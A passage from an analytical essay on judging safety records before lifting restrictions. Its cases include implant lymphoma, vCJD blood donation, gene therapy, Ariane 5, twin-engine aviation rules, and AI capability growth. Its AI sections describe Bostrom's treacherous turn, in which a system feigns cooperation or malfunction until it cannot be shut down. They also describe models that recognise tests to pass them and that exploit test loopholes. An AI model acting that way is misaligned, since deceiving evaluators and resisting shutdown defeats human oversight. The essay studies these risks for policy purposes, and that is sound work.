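If a fifth of the cases appear within three or four years, the 1,722 women amount to about 344 effective patients. At the higher risk of 1 in 3,817, there would have been a 91% chance of seeing no lymphoma, even if every woman had received textured implants. With the ten years of data that Public Citizen wanted, the chance would still have been about three in four. To rule out a risk of that size, the companies would have had to follow about 23,000 women with textured implants for eight years.

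Longer studies would have been much more useful for the common complications. Among women with a first reconstruction in Mentor's study, surgeons had removed the implants of 13% within three years and 23% within eight.

Since tests for genetic damage were negative, the FDA did not ask Mentor for further cancer tests. The company supplied some anyway, but they used silicone gel, and the lymphoma is linked to the implants' textured surface. At least 352 of the reported cases involved implants filled with salt water. These had stayed on sale throughout the restriction, and many women had chosen them because silicone-filled implants were unavailable. Keeping silicone-filled implants off the market after 2006 would therefore have been a poor way to prevent the lymphoma, because women could still have received textured implants filled with salt water.

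On the evidence available in 2006, then, the approval was reasonable. The feared illnesses had not shown up in decades of use and research, and the women who ran the remaining risk were the ones who chose the implants. (The question of illness throughout the body is not quite closed. The National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, points to a later study of almost 100,000 women that found higher rates of several rare diseases among those with silicone implants.)

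The follow-up was the weaker part of the decision. By 2011 Mentor had eight years of follow-up on only 58% of the women in its original study, and the FDA acknowledged that low follow-up made rare complications hard to detect. Suppose that 40% of the women in one of the large studies had textured implants, roughly the proportion in Mentor's earlier study, and that half of the lymphomas appear within the study's ten years. At the higher risk, the chance of observing no cases would be 12% if every woman stayed in the study and 28% if four in ten dropped out. The FDA found the link largely by collecting reports of individual cases.

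### Blood donors and variant CJD

In 1996 British doctors identified variant CJD (vCJD), which people probably catch by eating beef from cattle with BSE. Nobody knew how many Britons were infected but had no symptoms, or whether they could pass the disease on through their blood. In 1999 the FDA recommended that American blood centres turn away donors who had spent long periods in the United Kingdom, although nobody had yet documented an infection through a transfusion.

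The fear that transfusions could spread vCJD turned out to be justified. Eighteen of the 178 people who developed vCJD in the UK had given blood that investigators traced to 67 recipients. Four of these recipients probably caught the infection from the transfusion. Three died of vCJD. The fourth died of another cause and had no symptoms of vCJD, but had the abnormal protein in the spleen. Researchers described the first of these cases in 2004, five years after the American restriction began. Lifting the restriction in 2003 because no transfusion was known to have infected anyone would have been a serious mistake.

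The FDA lifted the restriction in two steps. In 2020 it stopped barring donors for time spent in most of Europe but still barred people who had spent three months or more in the UK, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In May 2022 it removed the bar for time spent in the UK, Ireland and France too. It still could not be certain that no infected donor remained, and it relied on several other kinds of evidence.

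British cases peaked at 28 in 2000 and fell afterwards. The last two reported deaths were in 2013 and 2016, and there was no sign of a second wave.

**Known incubation periods.** Most of the exposure to infected beef had ended by 1996, so the average time since exposure has since risen by about a year every year. It rises more slowly for a growing technology because new exposures keep being added. By 2022, even the latest of these beef exposures had happened about 26 years earlier, which is close to the average delay for CJD from growth hormone. If vCJD, the form caught from beef, develops about as slowly, a large share of the cases should have appeared by then.

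A British advisory committee used risk models to estimate that ending the UK's special precautions for plasma, the liquid part of blood, would cause one or two extra cases of vCJD over the next 50 years. The FDA checked the models and judged them valid.

A second safeguard is to filter white cells out of donated blood, which lowers the risk of passing on vCJD. American blood centres now do this for 97% of red-cell and platelet units. The three fatal British infections, at least, came from unfiltered blood.

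The estimate of one or two cases influenced the decision most because regulators could compare it with the benefit of having more donors. An earlier FDA model had ranked countries by risk without estimating how many people transfusions would infect, so it could not show what the restriction achieved. An absolute estimate made several years earlier would have been less certain, but it might have ended the restriction sooner. The European Blood Alliance's *EBA Plasma collection statement vCJD Oct 2022* (2022) urged other European countries to consider similar analyses, which is better advice than to copy the American decision.

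The FDA's reasoning about ordinary CJD, which has never been known to spread by transfusion, shows how regulators use effective exposure. British and American researchers traced 1,052 people who had received blood from donors later found to have CJD, and none had developed it. The FDA highlighted the 340 who had lived at least five years after the transfusion, since the others might have died before the disease could appear. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk is 0.9% for these 340 people, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Five years may still be too short, because CJD from growth hormone took at least fourteen years to appear, although the fatal vCJD infections from transfusions took less than about ten.

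### Gene therapy

A gene therapy may alter a patient's cells for life, so some of its harms may take many years to appear. The FDA approves these treatments based on shorter trials and expects the company to keep following patients afterward.

The FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) bases the length of follow-up on how the treatment works. It recommends fifteen years for treatments that insert genes into a patient's chromosomes, up to fifteen for gene editing, and up to five for treatments that use adeno-associated virus, which mostly does not alter the chromosomes. It also recommends that patients have a physical examination every year for the first five years, and that researchers then contact them at least once a year. A company can propose a shorter period if, for example, tests no longer detect the inserted material in the body.

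These are recommendations, but the FDA can require follow-up as a condition of approving a product. It did so in September 2022 with Skysona, which treats boys with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain. Skysona inserts a working gene into the patient's blood stem cells, and an insertion in the wrong place can cause cancer.

When Skysona was approved, 3 of the 67 boys in its trials had developed a blood cancer. The FDA (2025) announced that the number had risen to 10, or 15%, by July 2025, with diagnoses between 14 months and 10 years after treatment. The seven new cases came from the same 67 boys, so the apparent risk more than tripled because more time had passed. If no more of them fall ill, F, the share of eventual cases that had appeared, was 30% at approval. The FDA responded by restricting Skysona to patients without a matched stem-cell donor and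 recommending lifelong monitoring.

Waiting fifteen years before approval would have shown how large the risk was, but patients would have died in the meantime. CGTLive, a news site on cell and gene therapy, quotes a finding that 81% of the boys in the trials were alive after four years without a major disability or blood cancer. For a boy with no matched donor, those odds may well justify the danger.

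Following patients after approval works when doctors know who they are, the patients accept the risk for themselves, and their number grows slowly. Even then it is hard to sustain. In a discussion reported in *Who Should Track Gene Therapy Outcomes Long Term?* (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026), the former FDA regulator Nicole Verdun said that patients are hard to keep in a study once they feel healthy. Treatments also pass from one company to another, while the duty to follow patients stays tied to a particular sponsor. Pink Sheet's *Shorter Gene Therapy Postmarket Studies ‘On The Table’* reports that, after complaints about the burden, the FDA under Verdun had considered changing the requirement to follow patients for fifteen years. But in a 2025 draft, the agency still said that some patients may need monitoring for life, according to FDA Law Blog's *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring* (2025).

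### Choosing how long to wait

When the latency is roughly known, the reviewer can calculate how long to wait. Suppose the restriction should be lifted only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 users will eventually be harmed. Showing this with 95% confidence takes an effective exposure of 3,000 users. If 6,000 people started using the technology at about the same time, the reviewer must wait until half of any harms would have appeared, which would take eight years for a disease as slow as the implant lymphoma. With 30,000 people, the reviewer must wait only until a tenth would have appeared.

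More users can shorten the wait for a harm to appear, but never below the shortest latency. However many patients had taken growth hormone, the danger would not have shown in the first thirteen years. The earliest users matter most, so somebody should list them at the start and keep in touch with them.

Reviewers should distrust latency estimates based on the cases seen so far, because the slowest cases have yet to appear. In the FDA's lymphoma reports, the longest interval rose from 34 years in April 2022 to 40 years by June 2023. The bias toward short latencies is worse for a fast-growing technology, where most exposures are too recent to have produced a slow case.

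If the latency is unknown, the reviewer can estimate it from a harm with a similar mechanism, as growth-hormone CJD provides a rough guide for vCJD. The reviewer can also look for a sign that appears before the illness, which shortens the wait. For example, doctors monitor Skysona patients for a single family of blood cells crowding out the others, which can be an early step towards cancer. A related uncertainty is whether a gene therapy persists in the body. The FDA's guidance sensibly recommends that a company that does not know either assume that it does or run animal tests to find out.

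The reviewer can then repeat the calculation with several plausible latencies. If lifting the limit would be safe under all of them, the exact latency does not matter. If the answer depends on the latency, the reviewer should keep the limit, or at least keep the number of new users small, while the first group ages and researchers study the mechanism.

A clean safety record cannot rule out a harm that takes longer to appear than anyone has yet been exposed to the technology. This is true of every technology, so it cannot by itself justify keeping a restriction. Those who want to wait longer should be able to explain how the delayed harm would occur and what evidence would show that it is not occurring.

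## Judging a record earned by a less capable version

Waiting for slow harms to appear works only if the technology stays the same in the meantime. People who had lived with silicone implants for ten years had received much the same product that the FDA was reviewing. With software, and especially AI, the version with the clean record is often out of use by the time someone asks to lift the restriction.

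An old version's safety record applies to a new version only if the new one couldn't fail more often or more severely. If an airline replaces its 50-seat planes with equally reliable 500-seat ones, the crash rate stays the same but each crash can kill ten times as many people.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, lost its guidance about 30 seconds after lift-off, veered off course and exploded. The fault was in the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced what happened:

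1. One routine aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that ground staff could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but they left it in.
2. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could not hold large values. Seven variables were at risk of causing an error of this kind. Programmers protected four and left three, including this one, because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.
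3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded the limit. The software then shut down its computer, as the specification required after any such error.
4. The backup unit could not take over. It ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier.
5. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The sudden turn tore the rocket apart.

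On Ariane 4's flight path, the number could not reach the limit, so faulty and sound software would both have produced a clean record. Another thousand Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about this fault.

The Board presumed that engineers had kept the routine because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. It also criticised the project's wider habit of considering software correct until someone showed it to be at fault. It wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that software would be assumed faulty until accepted methods showed it was correct.

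Engineers could have tested the unit before the flight by feeding it simulated signals for Ariane 5's flight path, and the Board found that this would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the unit's specification, and in 1992 they dropped a plan to include the real units in full flight simulations. After the crash, investigators ran a simulation with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the new measures could cost up to $320 million.

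Engineers could still have used Ariane 4's flights to measure how close the number came to its limit. An engineer who knew that, and knew how much faster Ariane 5 would gain speed, would have had good reason to worry. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check the unprotected variables.

### How much credit a replacement can take

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini first calculated how long a system with a clean record is likely to go on working, and later studied how much of that record can count as evidence for a replacement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers equipment such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Let *a* be the chance that the old system fails when it has to act, and *c* the reviewer's confidence that the new system is no worse.

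1. If the new system is no worse, which has probability c, it fails with a chance of at most a.
2. If it is worse, which has probability 1 − c, nothing limits how bad it is. A cautious reviewer assumes that it always fails.
3. The average chance of failure is therefore at most c × a + (1 − c).

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the reviewer is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The new system's worst-case chance of failure per demand is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 10%, a hundred times the old rate. Even if the old system were perfect, the worst case would still be 10%. Once the old system is fairly reliable, a longer record for it barely lowers this figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about whether the new system is worse.

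Testing the new system quickly reduces that doubt. The table shows the worst case for the same figures if the reviewer is only 99% sure that the old system's failure rate was as low as 1 in 1,000.

| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case average chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Ten tests help so much because a system that nearly always failed would not pass them. The figure then stops improving at 0.1%, because the reviewer has claimed only that the old system was at least that good and that the new one is no worse. To get a lower figure, the reviewer needs evidence that the old system may have been much better than 0.1%, or even free of faults.

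Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. A reviewer who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start with the same beliefs about its failure rate, then update them with test results. This can be far too optimistic, because a better system's remaining faults can be harder to find. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 10% of the time. After 100 clean tests of the new system, the shortcut gives an average failure rate of about 3 in a million. But the engineers may have removed most of the faults, so that if the old one fails 10% of the time, the new one fails 1% of the time. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, and the average failure rate after 100 clean tests is then 0.27%, a thousand times higher than the shortcut gives.

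Salako, Strigini and Zhao note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that certifiers often rely on comparisons with earlier use, under names such as "proven in use". The FDA, for example, clears many new medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Yet Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c, the confidence that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. They argue for keeping c below 100% because a repair can introduce a new fault, and a part that meets its own specification better can still make the whole system less reliable if the specification is wrong.

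The same calculation applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment, and Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as an example. For that flight, c was the confidence that the new flight path would be no harder on the software than the old one. However, the calculation treats all failures alike, so a reviewer who weighs expected harm against benefit must also consider how much harm the new version could cause.

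### Harms that need more power

Some harms can occur only once a technology reaches a certain level of capability. Below that level, a dangerous technology and a safe one are both certain to show no harm of this kind. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so a clean record doesn't change the odds that the technology is dangerous in this way, however many uses the record covers.

The capability at which a technology becomes dangerous is often unknown. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 20% chance that the versions in use had already reached that capability. Even if those versions would then certainly have caused harm that somebody noticed, a clean record multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.8, which lowers the probability from 10% to 8.2%. More use of the same versions cannot lower it further.

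The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If earlier chatbots lacked the necessary knowledge, the fact that nobody used one to build such a weapon is no evidence about the new models. Their record is good evidence about harms they could have caused, such as giving bad medical advice. A reviewer therefore has to check, for each feared harm, whether the old version could have caused it.

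### Behaving well while weak

In these examples the weaker version cannot do the damage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system's behaviour might also improve steadily as it became more capable, until it was capable enough to be dangerous.

Bostrom imagines decades in which AI drives cars and aims weapons. Some systems cause accidents, a few of them fatal, and engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer. People conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out. Bostrom concludes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this change a treacherous turn.

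Such a turn could happen in several ways. A system whose goals conflict with people's might cooperate only until they can no longer switch it off. It might also accept being shut down, or malfunction in a reassuring way, if that led engineers to trust a successor with similar goals. An AI could also turn without having pretended at first. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it gives helpful answers and earns money because those are the only methods it has. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably.

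*Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes two of the thresholds. At one, a system can take what it wants by force, so it gains less from trade. At the other, it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

If Bostrom is right, a record-based regime is badly suited to AI. Each clean year justifies looser limits, so the limits are loosest when the record stops applying. A clean record might even be slight evidence of danger, because a system trying to win people's trust would take more care than a harmless one to avoid mistakes they could see.

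Bostrom's story shows that such a turn is possible, but not how likely it is. A reviewer who used it to reject every clean record would make the restriction permanent, and Chief Justice Roberts objected to the argument from deterrence for the same reason. How much the story should count depends on whether there would be some warning before the turn.

### Whether there would be a warning

Critics can reply that AI capabilities arrive gradually, so people would have time to react to each new danger. Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, support the claim that progress is gradual. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant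 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The trend is steady, with no single leap from harmless to dangerous.

Progress is also very fast, with more than three doublings in the course of a year-long review. It may be speeding up too, because AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

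Gradual progress can produce an abrupt change in what a system can do. If a harmful plan has 50 steps and all of them must succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan 8% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Someone who measured only single steps would see a small improvement from an already high score.

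A second reply is that a serious failure should appear in a small form first. A system that had only just become able to deceive people would presumably be bad at it, and somebody would catch it. Small failures don't always come first, though. The Ariane 5 software worked perfectly until the number passed its limit, and then it stopped completely. But AI has already had smaller failures. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, and say that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often. The second finding counts against the strongest version of Bostrom's story, in which nothing looks wrong until the end.

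But these small failures also mean that AI's record is no longer clean, and they help only if people treat them as warnings. In Bostrom's imagined history, there are plenty of accidents, but they come from incompetence, so they become rarer as the systems improve, and people take the decline as proof of safety in general. A reviewer should therefore ask what caused each small failure. A more capable version will probably do better if the model lacked skill, but if the model skilfully did something its developers did not want, a more capable version may do it more effectively.

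The third reply is that a bad disposition has to exist before it can do damage, so researchers can test for it. They can give a weak system an apparent opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. This is the most useful of the three replies, because it would let people learn about a disaster before it happens. But such tests have become harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

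A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test. For example, if a test would catch 90% of dangerous models that mistook it for real use, but every model that recognised it would behave well, it would catch none of the dangerous models that recognised it. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily dangerous, since a well-behaved model might recognise it too.

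| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Probability of danger after a pass, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 10% |

Repeating the test a thousand times does not help if the model recognises it every time, because the failure cannot occur under those conditions, just as it could not on an Ariane 4 flight. Researchers can try to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, for example by building them from real tasks, and should measure how often models still recognise them. Without that figure, a reviewer cannot tell which row of the table applies.

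### How fast an AI record ages

The METR doubling time gives a rough idea of how quickly a record becomes out of date. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, then t months ago it was

2^(−t / 3.6)

of what it is now. A year contains 12 / 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. The systems that began a one-year record could therefore complete tasks only about a tenth as long as today's systems can.

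For comparison, imagine an airliner whose range and load increase by 2% a year as engineers refine the design.

| Age of the use | AI task length, as a share of today's | Airliner's range and load, as a share of today's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 50% | 99% |
| 6 months | 31% | 99% |
| 1 year | 10% | 98% |
| 2 years | 1% | 96% |
| 3 years | 0.1% | 94% |

A reviewer might discount old use in proportion to these shares. With steady use, the AI record would then never count for more than 5.2 months of use at today's level, however many years it covered, while the airliner's record could count for up to about 50 years. This discount is only a rule of thumb, because a capability-dependent harm occurs only above some level of capability, and use below that level is no evidence about it. If the harm requires models that can do tasks half as long as today's models can, only the last 3.6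 months of the record count. If it requires tasks twice as long, none of the record counts, and models will reach that level in 3.6 months if the present trend continues.

This problem is worse for harms that take time to appear. If a harm takes six months to appear and requires a model that can handle half of today's task length, the record contains no evidence about it, because models that capable have been in use for only 3.6 months. Waiting a few more months would start to provide some evidence, but by then there would be stronger models with even less of a record.

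By the same calculation, if a reviewer uses a one-year record to lift a limit for the following year, the models at the end of that year will handle tasks about 100 times as long as the models at the start of the record could. Tying the permission to a particular version or a stated level of capability avoids this problem.

Time horizons are an imperfect measure, though the doubling time seems fairly secure. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. With a 10% change in either direction, horizons would grow between 8 and 13 times in a year. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not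 test and that might matter more.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. The best public models are well beyond that point, so their recent doublings probably reflect real gains. But the tasks mostly involve software, and nobody has shown that a model's danger rises in proportion to the length of task it can complete. The tenfold figure is a reason to doubt the comparison with the old systems, because it shows how different they were, but it does not show that the new ones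 are ten times as dangerous.

### What can stand in for the missing record

The most direct substitute for the old record is to test the new version at its new level of capability. After the Ariane 5 crash, the Inquiry Board recommended complete simulations before any mission, with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). For an AI model, that means testing the version that people will use, with the tools and access they will give it. In the example from Littlewood and colleagues, ten tests of the new system lowered the worst case more than any extension of the old system's record could have. Tests are weakest for very rare failures and for models that recognise when they are being tested.

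The second substitute is an explanation of why the failure cannot happen. Engineers set out such explanations in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that older safety cases assumed a fixed design with known ways of failing. With AI, developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and an organisation that uses the model may not know when the supplier updates it. The paper's list of argument types for AI includes causal explanations of why a system is safe and claims that a model lacks a particular harmful ability.

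A claim that a model is unable to do something is often the easiest to test, but it may stop being true as models improve. Suppose the feared act would take an expert 40 hours and the model's time horizon for such work is 10 hours. On the METR trend, the horizon would reach 40 hours after two doublings, or about seven months. The claim would stop being a safe basis for lifting the restriction sooner if a one-in-ten success rate were enough for disaster.

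Causal explanations can last longer, but they too depend on conditions. The Ariane programmers' explanation for leaving the number unprotected was correct for Ariane 4. But they did not record it in the source code, and it was obscured from outside reviewers by the volume of other documents, so nobody noticed that it no longer held for the new rocket. The Board asked engineers to give such justifications as much attention as the code, and to state all restrictions on the use of a piece of equipment. An explanation of why an AI model is safe should likewise state the level of capability and the kind of access for which it holds. For example, a claim that a model cannot reach the internet has to be checked again when the model gets better at finding security gaps.

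Small-scale trials, in which a limited number of people use the new version under supervision, start a new record for the version being judged. They are good at finding common faults, and they limit the damage if something goes wrong. They offer much less protection against the kind of system Bostrom described, because such a system would behave well while the trial was small and closely watched. A trial's record also applies to the version that took part, so if the developer replaces the model halfway through, the record has to start again, except for any earlier results the reviewer can justify counting by comparing the two versions.

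## Lifting a restriction in steps

A supervised trial can start a new record of use only if the restriction permits the trial. Under a complete ban, a regulator who waits for a clean record will never get one, because nobody is using the technology. If the regulator lifts the whole restriction at once, evidence comes quickly, but by then everyone is exposed to any danger it reveals.

A regulator can lift the limit in steps, allowing somewhat more use and studying the results before deciding on the next increase. A learner driver progresses in a similar way, from an empty car park to quiet streets and later to the motorway.

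Lifting a restriction in steps works only if the worst outcome of each step is small enough to bear. Capping the number of users achieves that if the harm affects users one at a time, but not if the danger is an organism that can spread by itself, because a single escape may be enough to cause the worst outcome. Each step must also produce evidence about the next one. An examiner who watches a learner drive around a car park for a hundred hours finds out little about how the learner will handle a motorway. Finally, the regulator must have the legal power to restore the limit, and restoring it must stop the harm, which it can't do if a dangerous recipe has already become public.

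### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) traces how American aviation regulators relaxed a limit in steps over decades. In 1953 regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the plane's speed with one engine out. At the time, piston engines failed about once every 4,000 hours. A fleet of 200 planes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect a double engine failure about every 16 years.

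Jet engines proved much more reliable, and in the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted jets with three engines. In 1977 it let some twin-engine jets fly up to 75 minutes from an airport on routes to the Caribbean, where the weather was mild and there were many airports. But twins still could not take the most direct routes across the North Atlantic.

When Boeing asked for a longer limit in the early 1980s, the FAA's head, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. He doubted that one engine could keep the plane in the air while also powering its electrical and hydraulic systems and keeping ice off the wings, and this worried him more than the chance of both engines failing. In response, Boeing added a fourth electrical generator and better cargo-hold fire suppression to its 767, and Helms reportedly softened.

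In 1985 the FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes for planes and airlines that qualified. The combination of plane and engine normally had to have 250,000 engine-hours of service (an engine-hour is one engine running for an hour) and no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The airline needed a year's experience with that combination. In December 1988 the FAA allowed 180 minutes if the shutdown rate was 0.02 or lower and the airline had flown for a year under the 120-minute limit.

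The early results were mixed. An FAA official admitted being a little surprised by the number of engine problems in the first six months. Boeing's 767s made about 13,000 flights under the new rules between May 1985 and December 1986, and crews turned back or diverted on 21 of them. In several cases, maintenance mistakes had caused an engine to lose oil, a problem that studying the engine's design would not have revealed.

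A 1987 report that the FAA had commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised how the agency assessed the risk. The FAA had based the limit on still air, so a strong headwind could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, while the fire suppression in the hold might last only a few minutes beyond the two hours. The FAA also did not require airlines to practise a long diversion on one engine, so the first one might take place with passengers on board. The agency at first refused to give the report to the pilots' union, but released it a year later.

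Even so, the longer-term results were very good. According to the FAA's rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, at most half the rate the agency had once thought was the best the industry could achieve. Extended-operations flights by twin-engine planes rose worldwide from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. In 2003 a United Airlines Boeing 777 lost an engine over the Pacific, flew for 177 minutes on the other and landed safely in Hawaii.

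### Why the shutdown rate was a good test

The loss of both engines was too rare for the FAA to wait for a record of such disasters, so the agency used a precursor, the loss of one engine, which was common enough to count. A simplified calculation shows how the two are related. Let r be the chance that an engine stops in any hour of flight, and T the number of hours to the nearest airport.

1. Either engine may stop first, so the chance of losing one in any hour is about 2r.
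2. The other engine must then keep running for T hours, and the chance that it fails in that time is about r × T.
3. The chance per flight hour of losing both for unrelated reasons is therefore about 2r²T.

| Engines and limit | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Loss of both engines for unrelated reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piston engines, 60 minutes | 0.25 | Once in 8 million flight hours |
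| 1985 rule, 120 minutes | 0.05 | Once in 100 million |
| 1988 rule, 180 minutes | 0.02 | Once in about 420 million |
| Rate achieved later, 180 minutes | 0.01 | Once in about 1.7 billion |

The figures are calculated as if the plane were always as far from an airport as the rule allows, which overstates the risk. They also leave out the higher chance that the remaining engine will fail when it works harder, which understates the risk.

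Because the shutdown rate r is squared, lowering it more than made up for a longer diversion. The 1988 rule let planes fly 50% farther from an airport, yet by this measure the flights were about four times safer than the 1985 rule required.

It would take 300 million flight hours without a double engine failure to show, from that record alone, that planes lose both engines less than once in 100 million hours. Estimating how often a single engine shuts down takes far fewer hours. An engine that just meets the 1985 standard will shut down about 12 times in 250,000 engine-hours, which is enough for a rough estimate. Engineers can also study the cause of each shutdown, and the FAA made its approvals conditional on fixing those causes.

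Measuring the precursor also made it possible to get evidence before lifting the limit. Engines run over land as well as over water, so a new engine could build up its hours on routes close to airports, where a shutdown was seldom worse than an unplanned landing. A reviewer of another technology should likewise ask whether people can observe some of the events that lead to disaster where they do little damage.

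A low shutdown rate does not measure the risk of a single cause stopping both engines at once. In 1983 a Canadian 767 took off with about half the fuel it needed because of a unit conversion error, and the pilots had to glide it to a disused air base. In 2001 the crew of another twin-engine airliner did not notice a fuel leak and landed without power at an airport in the eastern Atlantic. Extra engines would not have helped either plane, since they too would have run out of fuel. The FAA's 2007 rule requires a low-fuel warning on newly designed long-range airliners.

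DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no flight under these rules had been lost to a danger they were meant to address. This excludes several crashes, including some that investigators attributed to pilots' actions. It is a fair way to judge the rules, but the fuel incidents show that the result depends heavily on which dangers the people who wrote them had anticipated.

### When tests replace a step

Boeing wanted its next airliner, the 777, to be allowed to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport from its first day of service. The existing rules required airlines to have two years of experience first. In June 1994 the FAA agreed to accept tests instead. It required Boeing to design out the faults that had stopped engines on earlier planes, and the engine makers to put each new engine through 3,000 simulated flights. Test crews flew eight 180-minute diversions on one engine, which together lasted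 as long as all the diversions 767s had made in their first five years under the rules.

The FAA approved the plane in May 1995. European regulators were more cautious and at first allowed only 120 minutes. United Airlines also kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots' union.

The tests worked well for the 777, because manufacturers had decades of evidence about how jet engines fail. They were less reliable for new technology, such as the large lithium-ion batteries that Boeing first used on the 787. These batteries save weight but can overheat and burn. In January 2013, little more than a year after the plane entered service, batteries failed on two 787s within nine days. Regulators grounded all 50 that airlines were flying. Three months later they let the plane return with a redesigned battery in a steel case, although nobody yet knew why the original batteries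 had failed.

Grounding 50 planes was expensive but possible. If several thousand had been in service, regulators would have faced much greater pressure to keep them flying. A step that is legally easy to reverse can become hard to reverse in practice once enough people depend on it. The size of each step therefore matters even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

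Relaxing a limit in steps makes sense only if people expect to learn something between steps. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, showed that people who expect better information later may have reason to take more risk now, rather than less, because they will be able to cut back if the news is bad.

In one model, using a technology today adds to a stock of possible damage, as pollution does. The prospect of learning justifies more caution if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how much more they set aside when the future becomes uncertain. In a common version of the model, only people whose aversion to risk is fairly low meet this condition. The prospect of learning is therefore a weaker argument for caution than it sounds, though it becomes stronger if the damage is irreversible.

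Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Under reasonable conditions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the industries where it could do the least damage, and to speed up once people are fairly sure that it is safe.

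They also find that when a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. In their model, as a technology becomes more capable, the damage it does if it goes wrong grows along with its benefits. Without regulation, companies may adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

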